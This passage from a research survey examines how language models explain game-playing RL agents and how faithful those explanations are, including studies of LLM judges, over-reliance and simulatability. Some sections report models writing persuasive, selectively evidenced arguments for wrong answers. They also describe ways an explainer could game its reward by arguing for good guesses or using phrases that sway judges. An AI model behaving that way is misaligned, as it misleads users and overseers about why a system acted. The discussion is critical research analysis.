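| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

Belouadah and colleagues report that, on average, tree search improved soundness by 23 per cent and fidelity by 17 per cent in larger models, and fine-tuning improved them by 58 and 52 per cent in smaller ones. They don't state how they calculated these percentages. CartPole was easier, and all three fine-tuned models got perfect scores there.

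Tree search depended heavily on the evaluator. Using DeepSeek R1 as the evaluator raised the soundness of Llama 70B's Lunar Lander explanations from 1.22 to 1.90. Replacing only the critic raised it to 1.27, probably because a weak evaluator can't recognise a good revision.

The evaluator also awards up to 2 points for fluency if it considers a text correct. A sound, fluent text that cites only one of the two main inputs would get 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points, while a sound but clumsy text that cites both would get 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The search would therefore favor the text that leaves out part of the reason.

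The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 barely needed any of this, and today's models are stronger. Models are therefore likely to misread the attributions only rarely, so it matters more whether the attributions are right.

### What the fidelity score measures

The researchers score fidelity, which is meant to measure whether a text gives the agent's actual reasons, by checking the text against the same attributions that the explainer had in its prompt. A high score therefore shows that the explainer reported the attributions accurately, not that the attributions explain the move. Even if the attributions were random numbers, an explainer that accurately reported the largest ones could still score 2, provided it also described the engines correctly.

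Integrated gradients can be misleading even when calculated correctly, because they depend on a baseline. Suppose an agent's score for firing the main engine is v × (1 − θ²), where v is the speed of descent and θ is the tilt, both scaled so that 1 is a high value. The lander is upright and falling fast, so θ = 0 and v = 1. With a baseline of zero for both, the method assigns 1 to speed. It assigns 0 to tilt because the tilt equals its baseline value, even though a tilt of 1 would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

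An explanation that cites only the speed would match these attributions. An explanation that the agent fired because it was both falling fast and upright would be more informative, but it could lose marks for citing an irrelevant input.

The soundness score doesn't fill this gap. Under the grading rules, the explanation that the agent "pushes left to move away from the pad" gets 0 because it contradicts the goal. If a badly trained agent really does tend to steer away from the pad, a true explanation would fail, while one that invents a benefit might pass. Any explanation that gets 0 for soundness also gets 0 for fidelity, which helps explain why the two scores are so similar in the table.

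CartPole and Lunar Lander at least avoid the problem of turning pixel attributions into statements about objects, because each input already has a name.

### How reliable is the automated judge?

Grading by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 grade the texts and took a majority vote. The abstract reports a weighted kappa of 0.77 between these judges and the human graders. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa counts confusing a grade of 0 with a grade of 2 four times as much as confusing a grade of 0 with a grade of 1.

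On the original 198 Lunar Lander texts, however, kappa was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The figure of 0.77 probably comes from a larger set, to which the researchers added texts with deliberate mistakes.

Human graders gave 148 of the 198 texts a soundness score of 2. A judge that always answered "2" would have been right 75 per cent of the time, and the actual judges were right 76 per cent of the time. The actual judges caught only 66 per cent of the unsound texts, though a constant answer of "2" would have caught none, and they recognised only one of the 12 borderline texts.

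On the larger set, the judges caught 76 of 95 unsound texts, or 80 per cent. The researchers attribute the improvement to a better balance between good and bad texts, but the planted errors may have been easier to spot. If their verdicts on the 38 original unsound texts did not change, the judges caught 25 of those and 51 (89 per cent) of the 57 new ones. A judge's performance on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it finds the errors that explainers make on their own.

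The judges also tended to give full marks to fluent texts that were only partly correct. Since the tree search also rewards fluency, it may produce the kind of text that these judges overrate.

### Choosing a tool for each question

A user who asks "Why did it do that?" may be asking about the inputs that mattered, the expected results, or the alternatives. In *TalkToAgent*, a coordinating language model picks a tool to suit the question. One tool computes attributions with DeepSHAP, and another splits the expected return by reward component and by time. The remaining tools simulate what would happen with a different action, a different style of control, or an entirely different policy. Another language model then explains the results.

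The coordinator chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples, and for 96.6 per cent without them. The questions were about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, not a game. These scores cover only the choice of tool. The researchers assessed the explanations by discussing a few examples.

Even the right tool may show why an action was good rather than why the agent chose it. Suppose a user asks why the kangaroo went right instead of up, and a simulation shows that going up would have led to a collision with a monkey. Avoiding the monkey is a good reason to go right, but it was not necessarily the agent's reason, because many policies map the state directly to action probabilities without simulating anything.

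### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access needed | What the text can be faithful to | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The agent's choices in many states, including new ones if DAgger trains the tree; named features | The tree | The tree picks the same action for a different reason |
| Raw record of play | Recorded states and actions | The recorded behaviour | The explainer assumes the purpose that the game suggests |
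| Attributions | The network and its gradients; named inputs | The attributions | The attributions miss something the choice depended on |
| Tool for each question | The network, a simulator and the reward function | The chosen tool's output | The output is correct but isn't the agent's reason |

Someone with full access to an agent could combine the tree and the attributions, since they are calculated separately. If the tree tests the ball's position but the opponent's paddle has the highest attribution, a program could flag the conflict before the explainer writes anything. Agreement between the two would be more reassuring, but not if both start from the same list of features, since both would then miss any feature left off the list.

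## Why a convincing explanation can be wrong about the agent

Programs were writing convincing reasons for a game agent's moves before today's language models existed. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes one for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The researchers called their method rationalisation and defined it as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had performed it. They argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own decisions, but that the reasons they make up on the spot still give others some insight. They acknowledged that the generated explanations need not reflect how the agent decided.

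### From players' spoken reasons to an agent's

To build the 2017 system, researchers had 12 people think aloud while playing, which gave 225 moves with a spoken reason for each. They turned these into a grammar that could produce many similar sentences, and trained a neural network to translate a game state and a move into such a sentence. On new examples, the network's sentence matched the intended grammar rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17 to 20 per cent of the time. The paper calls this accuracy, but it measures agreement with what a player would say about such a move, so a network with a perfect score could still be wrong about the agent every time.

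Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar in *Automated Rationale Generation* and trained a network directly on more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. For one move to the right, the trained network wrote that being closer to the centre leaves more time to react to cars from either side. That is a good reason for a person, but the kind of agent the researchers describe learns a table of expected returns for states and actions, which has no entry for reaction time.

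### How people rated the rationales

In the 2017 study, 53 adults imagined being trapped in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically across a Frogger-like field. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were, most often placing the rationales first, the announcements second and the numbers last. All three differences were statistically significant. One participant said the rationales let them "get into" the robot's mind, although it behaved the same way as the other two.

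The first study in the 2019 paper had 128 participants. Each watched five moves and rated three rationales for each move: one from the network, one that three researchers had picked as the best of the players' rationales, and one drawn at random from the players' rationales. Participants rated confidence in the character's ability, human-likeness, whether the rationale adequately justified the move, and whether it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's rationales scored clearly higher than the random ones on all four, and the hand-picked ones scored higher than the network's.

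Random reasons are a weak baseline, since many mention things that aren't on the screen. A bigger limitation is that all five moves came from human players. Participants rated how well a text helped them understand "the agent", but no agent had chosen the move, so the ratings can only measure plausibility. One participant described their test as "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

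A second study, with 65 participants, compared two versions of the network. One received only the 7 by 7 squares around the frog, which is about as much as an agent needs to play well. The other received the whole board and wrote more detailed explanations. Participants preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 when asked which gave them more confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. But if an agent sees only the 49 squares around it, it can't have chosen a move because of a log at the far end of the river, even if the explanation mentions one. Participants also took the more detailed explanations as a sign of long-term planning, although the moves were the same for both versions.

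Explanations don't always make a machine look more capable. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), participants found robots that explained their moves in a game more human-like than robots that only announced them, but not more competent. They were also no more likely to pick the explaining robots as the winner.

Numbers can also make an explanation more persuasive. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study with the same three kinds of explanation, in which the numbers were the agent's estimates of future reward. Participants with a background in AI associated these numbers with logical thinking even when they couldn't fully understand them. Participants without one concluded that a robot with such complicated numbers must be intelligent. Adding probabilities and attributions to a textual explanation gives readers something to check, but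 it may also increase the trust of those who don't check it.

### Why almost any move can be justified

A large language model doesn't need a collection of players' reasons. The task description gives it a goal, some dangers and some ways of dealing with them, which is enough to justify almost any sensible move. Suppose the kangaroo is to the left of ladder1 on the same floor. These justifications are invented, but any of them could follow from the published task description:

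| Action | Possible justification |
|---|---|
| Right | Ladder1 leads up towards the joey |
| Left | Stepping back leaves room to deal with monkeys before the climb |
| Fire | A punch keeps the way to the ladder clear |
| Do nothing | Waiting lets a danger pass before the climb |

None of these four explanations depends on the policy, so they would also fit an agent that moves at random. A user who reads only the explanation for the action taken can easily mistake it for a finding about the agent.

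The fact that readers find an explanation convincing is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose that half of all explanations give the real reason for the agent's action, and that readers find 90 per cent of those convincing and 80 per cent of the others. The chance that a convincing explanation gives the real reason is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53 per cent, only slightly above the initial 50 per cent.

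With a famous game, the explainer may not need the task description to write a convincing explanation, because its training data probably include manuals, reviews and players' tips. This knowledge is mostly right about the game, but it misleads when the agent has learned something other than pursuing the game's intended goal, such as staying on the ground floor to punch monkeys for points.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how well language models can defend wrong answers. They took 500 common-sense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and told the models to convince readers that it was correct. People rated how convincing the answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it by only 0.06,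 and GPT-3.5's by only 0.10.

Readers rated GPT-4's texts 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though every text supported a wrong answer. A model classified 79 per cent of the texts as using evidence selectively. An explainer that receives the facts about the ladder but not the nearby monkey can likewise mislead using only true statements. The experiment probably overstates the danger for games, because GPT-4 was instructed to argue strongly and not to mention that other answers were possible, while the Kangaroo prompt was only a request for an explanation.

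### Whether training favours plausible text

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of language models' explanations to training on human text and human feedback. They suspect that the feedback may even work against faithfulness. The people who give it can't see the model's computations, so they can't reward an explanation for describing them. Agarwal and colleagues add that most evaluations of explanations measure plausibility and that researchers have not agreed on a measure of faithfulness, so developers have little else to optimise for.

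This argument is based on incentives rather than an experiment, and later results partly contradict it. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that its explanations of its own answers became more faithful during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Admoni (2026) reports in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that training on preferences can make a model's explanations more faithful without making it worse at its task. Whether preference training harms faithfulness therefore depends on what it rewards.

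These results are about models that explain themselves. Developers could also train a game explainer to be faithful, but they would have to base the reward on tests of the agent rather than on readers' judgments. Admoni also warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations get more fluent and abstract. For example, "it prefers safe routes" is harder to check than "it moved left because a monkey was two squares to the right".

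### Failures in a disguised game

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tested whether language models explain what an agent did or recall what usually goes wrong in a well-known game. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 wrote 546 explanations of 47 failures in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander. They wrote another 132 for a disguised version of Lunar Lander, which hid the game's name and reversed its numbers.

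GPT-5 scored the texts on six qualities: following the prompt, correctness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and coherence. The disguise did not lower the scores overall, which is evidence against simple recall.

Correctness scores rose for DeepSeek-R1 but fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, even though the judge rated the latter two models' texts as more concise and helpful than before. An average over the six qualities can therefore rise while the explanations become less accurate, because most of those qualities concern how useful and readable a text is.

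Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think the drop is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying partly on memorized knowledge of the game. The reversed numbers may also simply have been harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the disguise may have been too thin to prevent the models from using that knowledge. The original prompt lists action names such as "Fire main engine", which would have been a strong hint if they stayed in the disguised version.

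### What a judge's score cannot show

Language models may favour text from their own family (self-preference). Since GPT-5 was also the judge, its narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that its explanations were better. A researcher reviewed the scores and found them mostly reliable, but the team treats this review as a plausibility check rather than a proper validation.

Persuasive text can also sway automated judges, so replacing human readers with a language model is cheaper but doesn't remove the risk of accepting a plausible but wrong explanation. The judges in the study by Belouadah and colleagues often gave full marks to fluent texts that were only partly correct. In the experiment by Ajwani and colleagues, arguments for wrong answers made those answers more convincing to two of the three language-model judges. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from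 people and 13,600 from language models on how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings.

Even a perfect judge could not have measured faithfulness in this study, because the judge only compared each explanation with the record of play and a person's explanation of the failure. In the published Frozen Lake example, the agent has a hole directly to its right, takes the action "right" and ends up in the hole. "It failed because it moved right into a hole" correctly explains the failure, but not why the policy chose "right". The prompt contains no information from inside the policy that could explain that choice. In other Frozen Lake failures, the agent may have chosen a safe direction and slipped, so the failure would be partly due to chance.

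The Lunar Lander prompt covers the last 50 steps before the crash, so the explanation concerns a whole descent rather than one action. The researchers write that the quality of the agents' policies is mostly irrelevant to what they tested.

### Whether explanations make people rely too much on a system

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. For example, a person might let a game-playing agent continue in a situation it can't handle because the explanations for its earlier actions sounded sensible.

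The best evidence comes from people who judge AI answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. In some conditions, a second model wrote an explanation afterwards, much as a game explainer does. There were 25 participants per condition, and they earned money for each correct judgement. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the published accuracy figures:

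| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results are less clear. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53 to 58 per cent, less than acceptance of right answers did, and the rise could easily be chance because each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation, at 47 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for one-sided explanations. Arguments for and against did best on this measure too, at 41 per cent.

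*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows more clearly how an explanation can help and harm at the same time. When participants received itemised advice and explanations in addition to the AI's overall advice, they followed correct advice 77 per cent of the time instead of 68, but they also followed incorrect advice 65 per cent of the time instead of 56. Because the AI was right in three quarters of the trials, the share of trials in which participants followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time and participants had behaved in the same way, that share would have fallen from 49.8 to 45.9 per cent.

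An agent that plays a game well can play badly when the game changes. A user who has read many explanations saying that a Pong agent moves to intercept the ball would have no reason to expect it to play worse against an opponent that moves less.

Other recent results mostly point the same way:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to increase people's reliance on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving their decisions. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they saw the prediction alone.
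- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.
- *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) is an exception. Explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in a language model that makes plans, perhaps because participants mainly cared whether the plans were correct.

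The closest study to the case of game agents is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), although it did not involve a language model. Towers, Du and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. When the explanation was a text describing the agent's next action, people were right 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Only 20.8 per cent of their "very confident" answers were right, although there were just 48 of these.

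Video clips of the agent in similar situations worked much better than the text, with 53.0 per cent correct. Yet participants rated their understanding almost equally for the text (3.50 out of 5) and the videos (3.56). People who say an explanation helped them understand an agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about it.

With the text, participants also chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although one of those two was correct in only 200. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is playing sensibly. A language model that supplies a sensible purpose would reinforce that belief.

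None of these experiments had people read a language model's explanations of a game agent and then decide whether to rely on the agent. It is reasonable to expect over-reliance in that situation, but researchers have not yet measured it.

### What plausible text is still good for

Some uses don't require an explanation to be faithful. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but telling the student so wouldn't help, while "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" does. An unfaithful explanation can also help someone learning a game, as long as it is true of the game, which is easy to check, and the move is a good one. If the move is a blunder, a convincing justification teaches the learner to make the same mistake.

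A plausible explanation can also help people decide what to test. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating language models' explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the system decided. If an explainer writes that the Pong agent moved up to reach the ball, a developer can move the ball and see whether the agent still goes up. If it does, that would count against the explanation, but the explanation was still useful because it led to the test. But the researchers also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so it is only useful in this way if someone runs the test.

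Unfaithful explanations can meet some of the needs of cooperation but not others. Ehsan and colleagues hoped that rationales would build rapport and be fast enough for people who work alongside an agent in real time, and an unfaithful explanation can do both. But partners also need to anticipate each other. Suppose the medic in the search-and-rescue game follows a fixed route, and the explainer writes that it is heading for a victim in the next room. The engineer may clear the rubble there, only for the medic to walk past, so even a friendly explanation would be worse than none.

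Unfaithful explanations do the most harm when someone needs to know the actual cause of a decision, for example to investigate an accident. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts epilepsy. Its explanation cites blood values, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction depends on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A more medically sensible explanation makes the doctor less likely to notice this mismatch.

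Palod and colleagues had the most success with arguments for and against an answer being correct. Similar arguments would only partly help here, because they would address whether going right was a good move, and the agent may have made a good move for a bad reason.

Rewording the explanation would keep its educational value without making a claim about the agent. For example, the explainer could write "A player might move right here to reach ladder1" instead of "The agent moved right to reach ladder1".

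## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the agent

If the kangaroo went right because ladder1 was on its right, someone who knows this should be better at predicting where it goes when the ladder is on its left. Researchers measure this property, called *simulatability*, by having readers predict the agent's actions in a set of states with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy. This avoids asking people whether the explanation convinced them, but an explanation can still score high without giving the true reason for the action.

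### Scoring the gain

Suppose readers predict an agent's moves correctly in 60 per cent of states without an explanation and in 75 per cent with it. (These numbers are invented.) Mayne and colleagues use two formulas:

gain = accuracy with − accuracy without = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

The normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. A value of 1 means readers predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it misled them. Normalising allows comparisons between easy and hard games, but the result becomes unstable when readers already predict well without the explanation. If they are already right in 98 of 100 states, one more correct answer gives a normalised gain of 0.5.

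The test needs to measure how accurately readers predict the agent without the explanation as well as with it. If readers score 75 per cent with the explanation but would have done so anyway, it has not improved their accuracy. Mayne and colleagues point out that an earlier study of language models, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), measured only accuracy with the explanation.

Small studies also measure gains imprecisely. If two separate groups each make 100 predictions, a measured gain of 15 points has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 predictions per group, the margin is about 6 points.

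The agent's own randomness limits the score too. If a policy's most probable action has a probability of 0.8 in every state, nobody can predict more than 80 per cent of its moves in the long run. A gain from 60 to 75 per cent would then be three quarters of the largest possible gain. For a noisy policy such as BlendRL's logical part, it makes more sense to have readers predict the most probable action than the one the agent sampled.

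### When the text gives the answer away

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest form of the test, in which users see a state s and an explanation of the policy for that state, then try to pick the agent's action π(s) from a list. This works in almost any game, but Gyevnar and Towers note that the explanation can't include the action. Users shown "The agent moved right to reach ladder1" would score perfectly even if "to reach ladder1" were removed.

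The experiment by Towers and colleagues with Ms. Pacman agents shows that an explanation could score well on such a test while barely helping people identify the agent's goal. One text described the agent's next action, which would have made that action trivial to predict, but people who read it identified the goal hardly more often than by guessing. People who read another text, which described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, identified the goal 34.9 per cent of the time. Their success rate was 50.5 per cent for an agent that lost lives on purpose and close to chance for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people probably identified its goal from the minus sign.

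*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for explanations that give away the answer. It groups the cases by whether a reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, calculates the gain in accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the action and raise accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent, while the other 10 leave it at 60. The plain gain is 36 points and the adjusted gain is 20. The correction can't help if every explanation names the action, as BlendRL's published explanations do, because one group is then empty.

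For texts like these, it is better to test readers on related states and to show both groups the original action. Suppose the agent goes right again in 70 of 100 related states. A reader who knows only the original move could answer "right" every time and score 70 per cent. If readers without the explanation score 60 per cent because they don't know that move, 10 of the 15 points in the earlier example could come from the word "right" in the explanation and only 5 from the reason it gives.

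### When the reader knows the game

Readers who know Kangaroo can predict many of a competent agent's moves without help, so even a true explanation helps them less. They may also reject a true but strange explanation, such as one about the kangaroo's x coordinate, and rely on their own idea of a good move.

Beginners pose the opposite problem, because an explanation can improve their predictions just by teaching them the game. Learning that ladders lead to the joey helps them predict any agent that climbs, even if the explanation contains nothing specific to this one. A useful control is a short guide to the game that doesn't mention the agent. If readers score 60 per cent with no text, 72 per cent with the guide and 75 per cent with the explanation, only the 3-point gain over the guide is evidence that they learned something about the agent.

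Readers can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* therefore grades a predicted action and the intent behind it separately. If the engineer goes south to clear rubble, a prediction that the engineer will go south to reach an unexplored room has the right action but the wrong intent.

### Language models explaining themselves

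Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without explanations for 18 language models that explained their own answers, for example about whether a patient has heart disease. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the explaining model's answers to related questions. They saw the original question and answer in both conditions, so an explanation could not improve their predictions just by repeating the answer.

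Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer, for example, would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with the 35.6 per cent measured for that model.

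Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some mislead the predictors. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women swapped places.

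These models were explaining their own behavior rather than a game agent's, but the design also applies to game agents, including the advice on choosing related cases. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing too little, because that doesn't test how several factors combine, and against artificial edits that produce incoherent cases. They also warn against cases so different from the original that the reader needs information the explanation doesn't contain. They therefore used real cases that differ from the original in at most two features.

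For Kangaroo, this could mean searching recorded games for states that differ in one or two facts, such as which side the ladder is on or whether a monkey is nearby. To score a single explanation, we would need readers to predict the agent's moves in many such states after reading it. One prediction for each of 100 explanations would only give an average score for the explainer.

### Training an explainer to make the agent predictable

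Developers can train an explainer to write explanations that help predict the agent, as well as measure whether they do. Yang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Their explainer receives the preceding states, actions and rewards but, unlike the explainers for BlendRL and INSIGHT, not the action it has to explain. Its explanation has to let someone else work out what the agent did next.

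During training, a second language model acts as a judge. It reads the context and the explanation, then completes the sentence "Thus, the decision is" by giving each possible action a score. The explainer's reward depends on the score of the action the agent took. The program recalculates this score after each sentence of the explanation, and the sentence's reward is the change in score. In an invented example, the score starts at 0.25 and becomes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.80 after three sentences, so their rewards are 0.15, −0.05 and 0.45. The explainer receives an additional reward of 1 at the end if the predicted action is correct.

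Small language models are unreliable judges, so Yang and colleagues don't use their scores directly. They train another network, a *rectified flow*, on the scores of three judges. It starts with random noise z₀, which has one number per possible action, and learns to move it in a nearly straight line to a judge's scores z₁. The training loss is

E‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t)‖², where z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

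Here t goes from 0 to 1, and φ is the network's estimate of the direction and speed of movement at each point, given the context and the explanation. After training, different random starting points lead to different scores, and this variation is meant to reflect how readers differ. The explainer's reward is the average score for the true action.

The argument for this extra step is mathematical. Suppose a judge's scores equal those of human readers plus Gaussian noise of size σ_r. Learning directly from the judge's scores leaves an error of up to √|A|·σ_r, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With a flow that starts from noise of size σ, this term becomes L·√|A|·|σ − σ_r|, where L is usually close to 1. With nine actions, σ_r = 1, σ = 0.8 and L = 1, the term falls from 3 to 0.6. Imperfect training adds some error in both cases.

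But this guarantee depends on the errors being random noise. If all three judges favour sensible-looking moves, they share a bias that choosing the right σ doesn't remove. The bound also covers only how well the flow reproduces human readers' judgements, not whether those readers have learned the agent's real reason.

The flow learns only from examples in which a judge gave the true action the highest score. In principle, it could learn to infer that action from the context without using the explanation, which would make the reward useless. A test suggests it didn't. On new texts that the judges had rejected, the flow favoured the true action for about 80 per cent of the good explanations but about 5 per cent of the bad ones.

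### How well the training worked

Yang and colleagues tested the explainer on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents control units in small battles, and on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o read each explanation and inferred the decision. The table shows how often it was right:

| Explainer | StarCraft | Professional exams (MMLU) | Maths problems (MathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
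| Trained with the flow | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Trained on the judges' scores directly | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Trained on example explanations only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| KTO, trained on good and bad examples | 72.1% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| ReFT, which trains step-by-step reasoning | 72.2% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini, without further training | 45.5% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The flow made a clear difference, and o3-mini's low StarCraft score suggests that general reasoning ability is a poor substitute for training on the agent's actual decisions. A fourth test measured how often an entire household task succeeded in a simulated home. The flow-trained explainer reached 70.2 per cent and o3-mini 67.7 per cent.

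The comparison has no row for GPT-4o without an explanation, so it ranks the explainers but doesn't show how much their explanations help GPT-4o. If GPT-4o could already infer 70 per cent of the StarCraft moves from the context, the best explainer would add only 6 points.

An explainer that isn't shown the action can still guess it and state it in the explanation, so Yang and colleagues masked any explicit statement of the decision and repeated the test. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points in StarCraft, 1.8 on the exams and 3.6 on the maths problems, so most of the score didn't depend on naming the answer. But masking can't remove strong hints such as "Only one enemy is within range", which identifies the target almost as clearly as naming it.

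In another test, 45 people each read three examples. Their predictions were 89.2 per cent correct with texts from the flow-trained explainer and 63.5 per cent correct with texts from ReFT. But this test used only maths problems, and in the published multiple-choice examples, the decision to be explained is the correct answer. A text that solves the problem therefore lets readers predict the decision, even if it doesn't describe how the decision was reached. Working out the best move would not reliably predict what a game agent with bad habits will do, so these results are weak evidence about agents.

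### What else the reward could teach

The reward goes up whenever a text makes the true action easier to infer. Naming the real reason is one way to do that, but there are others:

- **Arguing for a good guess.** The explainer can predict the action from the context and then write the most persuasive case for it. If it guesses well, it earns a high reward even when the argument has nothing to do with the policy.
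- **Describing good play.** If the agent usually makes the best move, an explainer can earn most of the reward by analysing the game and ignoring the agent.
- **Using phrases that sway the judges.** Some wording might push language models towards "attack" or "retreat" without giving a reason. Using three different judges makes this harder, and the human results on maths problems suggest that the texts there weren't a private code.
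- **Preferring a familiar reason.** Suppose a StarCraft agent always attacks the nearest enemy, which is usually also the weakest. Judges may find "it attacked the weakest enemy" more natural and give it a higher score than the truth.

An explainer trained this way is best understood as a surrogate that produces sentences. It can learn real regularities in the agent's behaviour, as a decision tree can, but it has no access to the policy's calculations and cannot detect when its guess is wrong. In about a quarter of the StarCraft cases, the action GPT-4o inferred from the text was not the one the agent took. A program could discard those texts, as the decision-tree method does when the tree's prediction differs from the agent's action.

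### Predicting an agent from its history

These tests often use language models as readers because they cost less than people. Their scores are meaningful only if they can use what they read, so it matters how well they can predict an agent. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models can form a working model of an agent from its recent states, actions and rewards.

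The 2024 preprint reports results for GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. The models received a description of the task and a stretch of play, and then predicted the next action. They also had to infer a past action from the states before and after it, and predict how the state would change. These are the results for the next action:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
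| Mountain Car (3 actions) | 81% | 69% | 87% | 33% |
| Acrobot (3 actions) | 46% | 45% | 65% | 33% |
| Pendulum (10 ranges of force) | 17% | 4% | 12% | 10% |

In Mountain Car, a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Random guessing is a weak baseline because a car that accelerates in one direction often keeps doing so for several steps. A reader that repeated the last action might predict well without understanding the agent.

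The Acrobot results suggest that the models were often predicting without such an understanding. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upwards. The largest model predicted about 65 per cent of the agent's actions, but it got the direction of change right for all six numbers in the next state less than 1 per cent of the time. Guessing "up" or "down" for each number would get all six right about 1.6 per cent of the time if both were equally likely.

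Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. GPT-3.5's best accuracy in Pendulum was 39 per cent when it chose one of ten ranges and 57 per cent when it gave a number that a program sorted into the same ranges. Giving the models more history usually helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, and Llama 3 70B sometimes got worse.

The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning over 50 steps of Mountain Car. All three models treated overshooting the goal as a risk, although the car only has to get past it. Some ignored minus signs and so misjudged the car's direction. Llama 3 8B made 25 mathematical errors, while the other two made two each.

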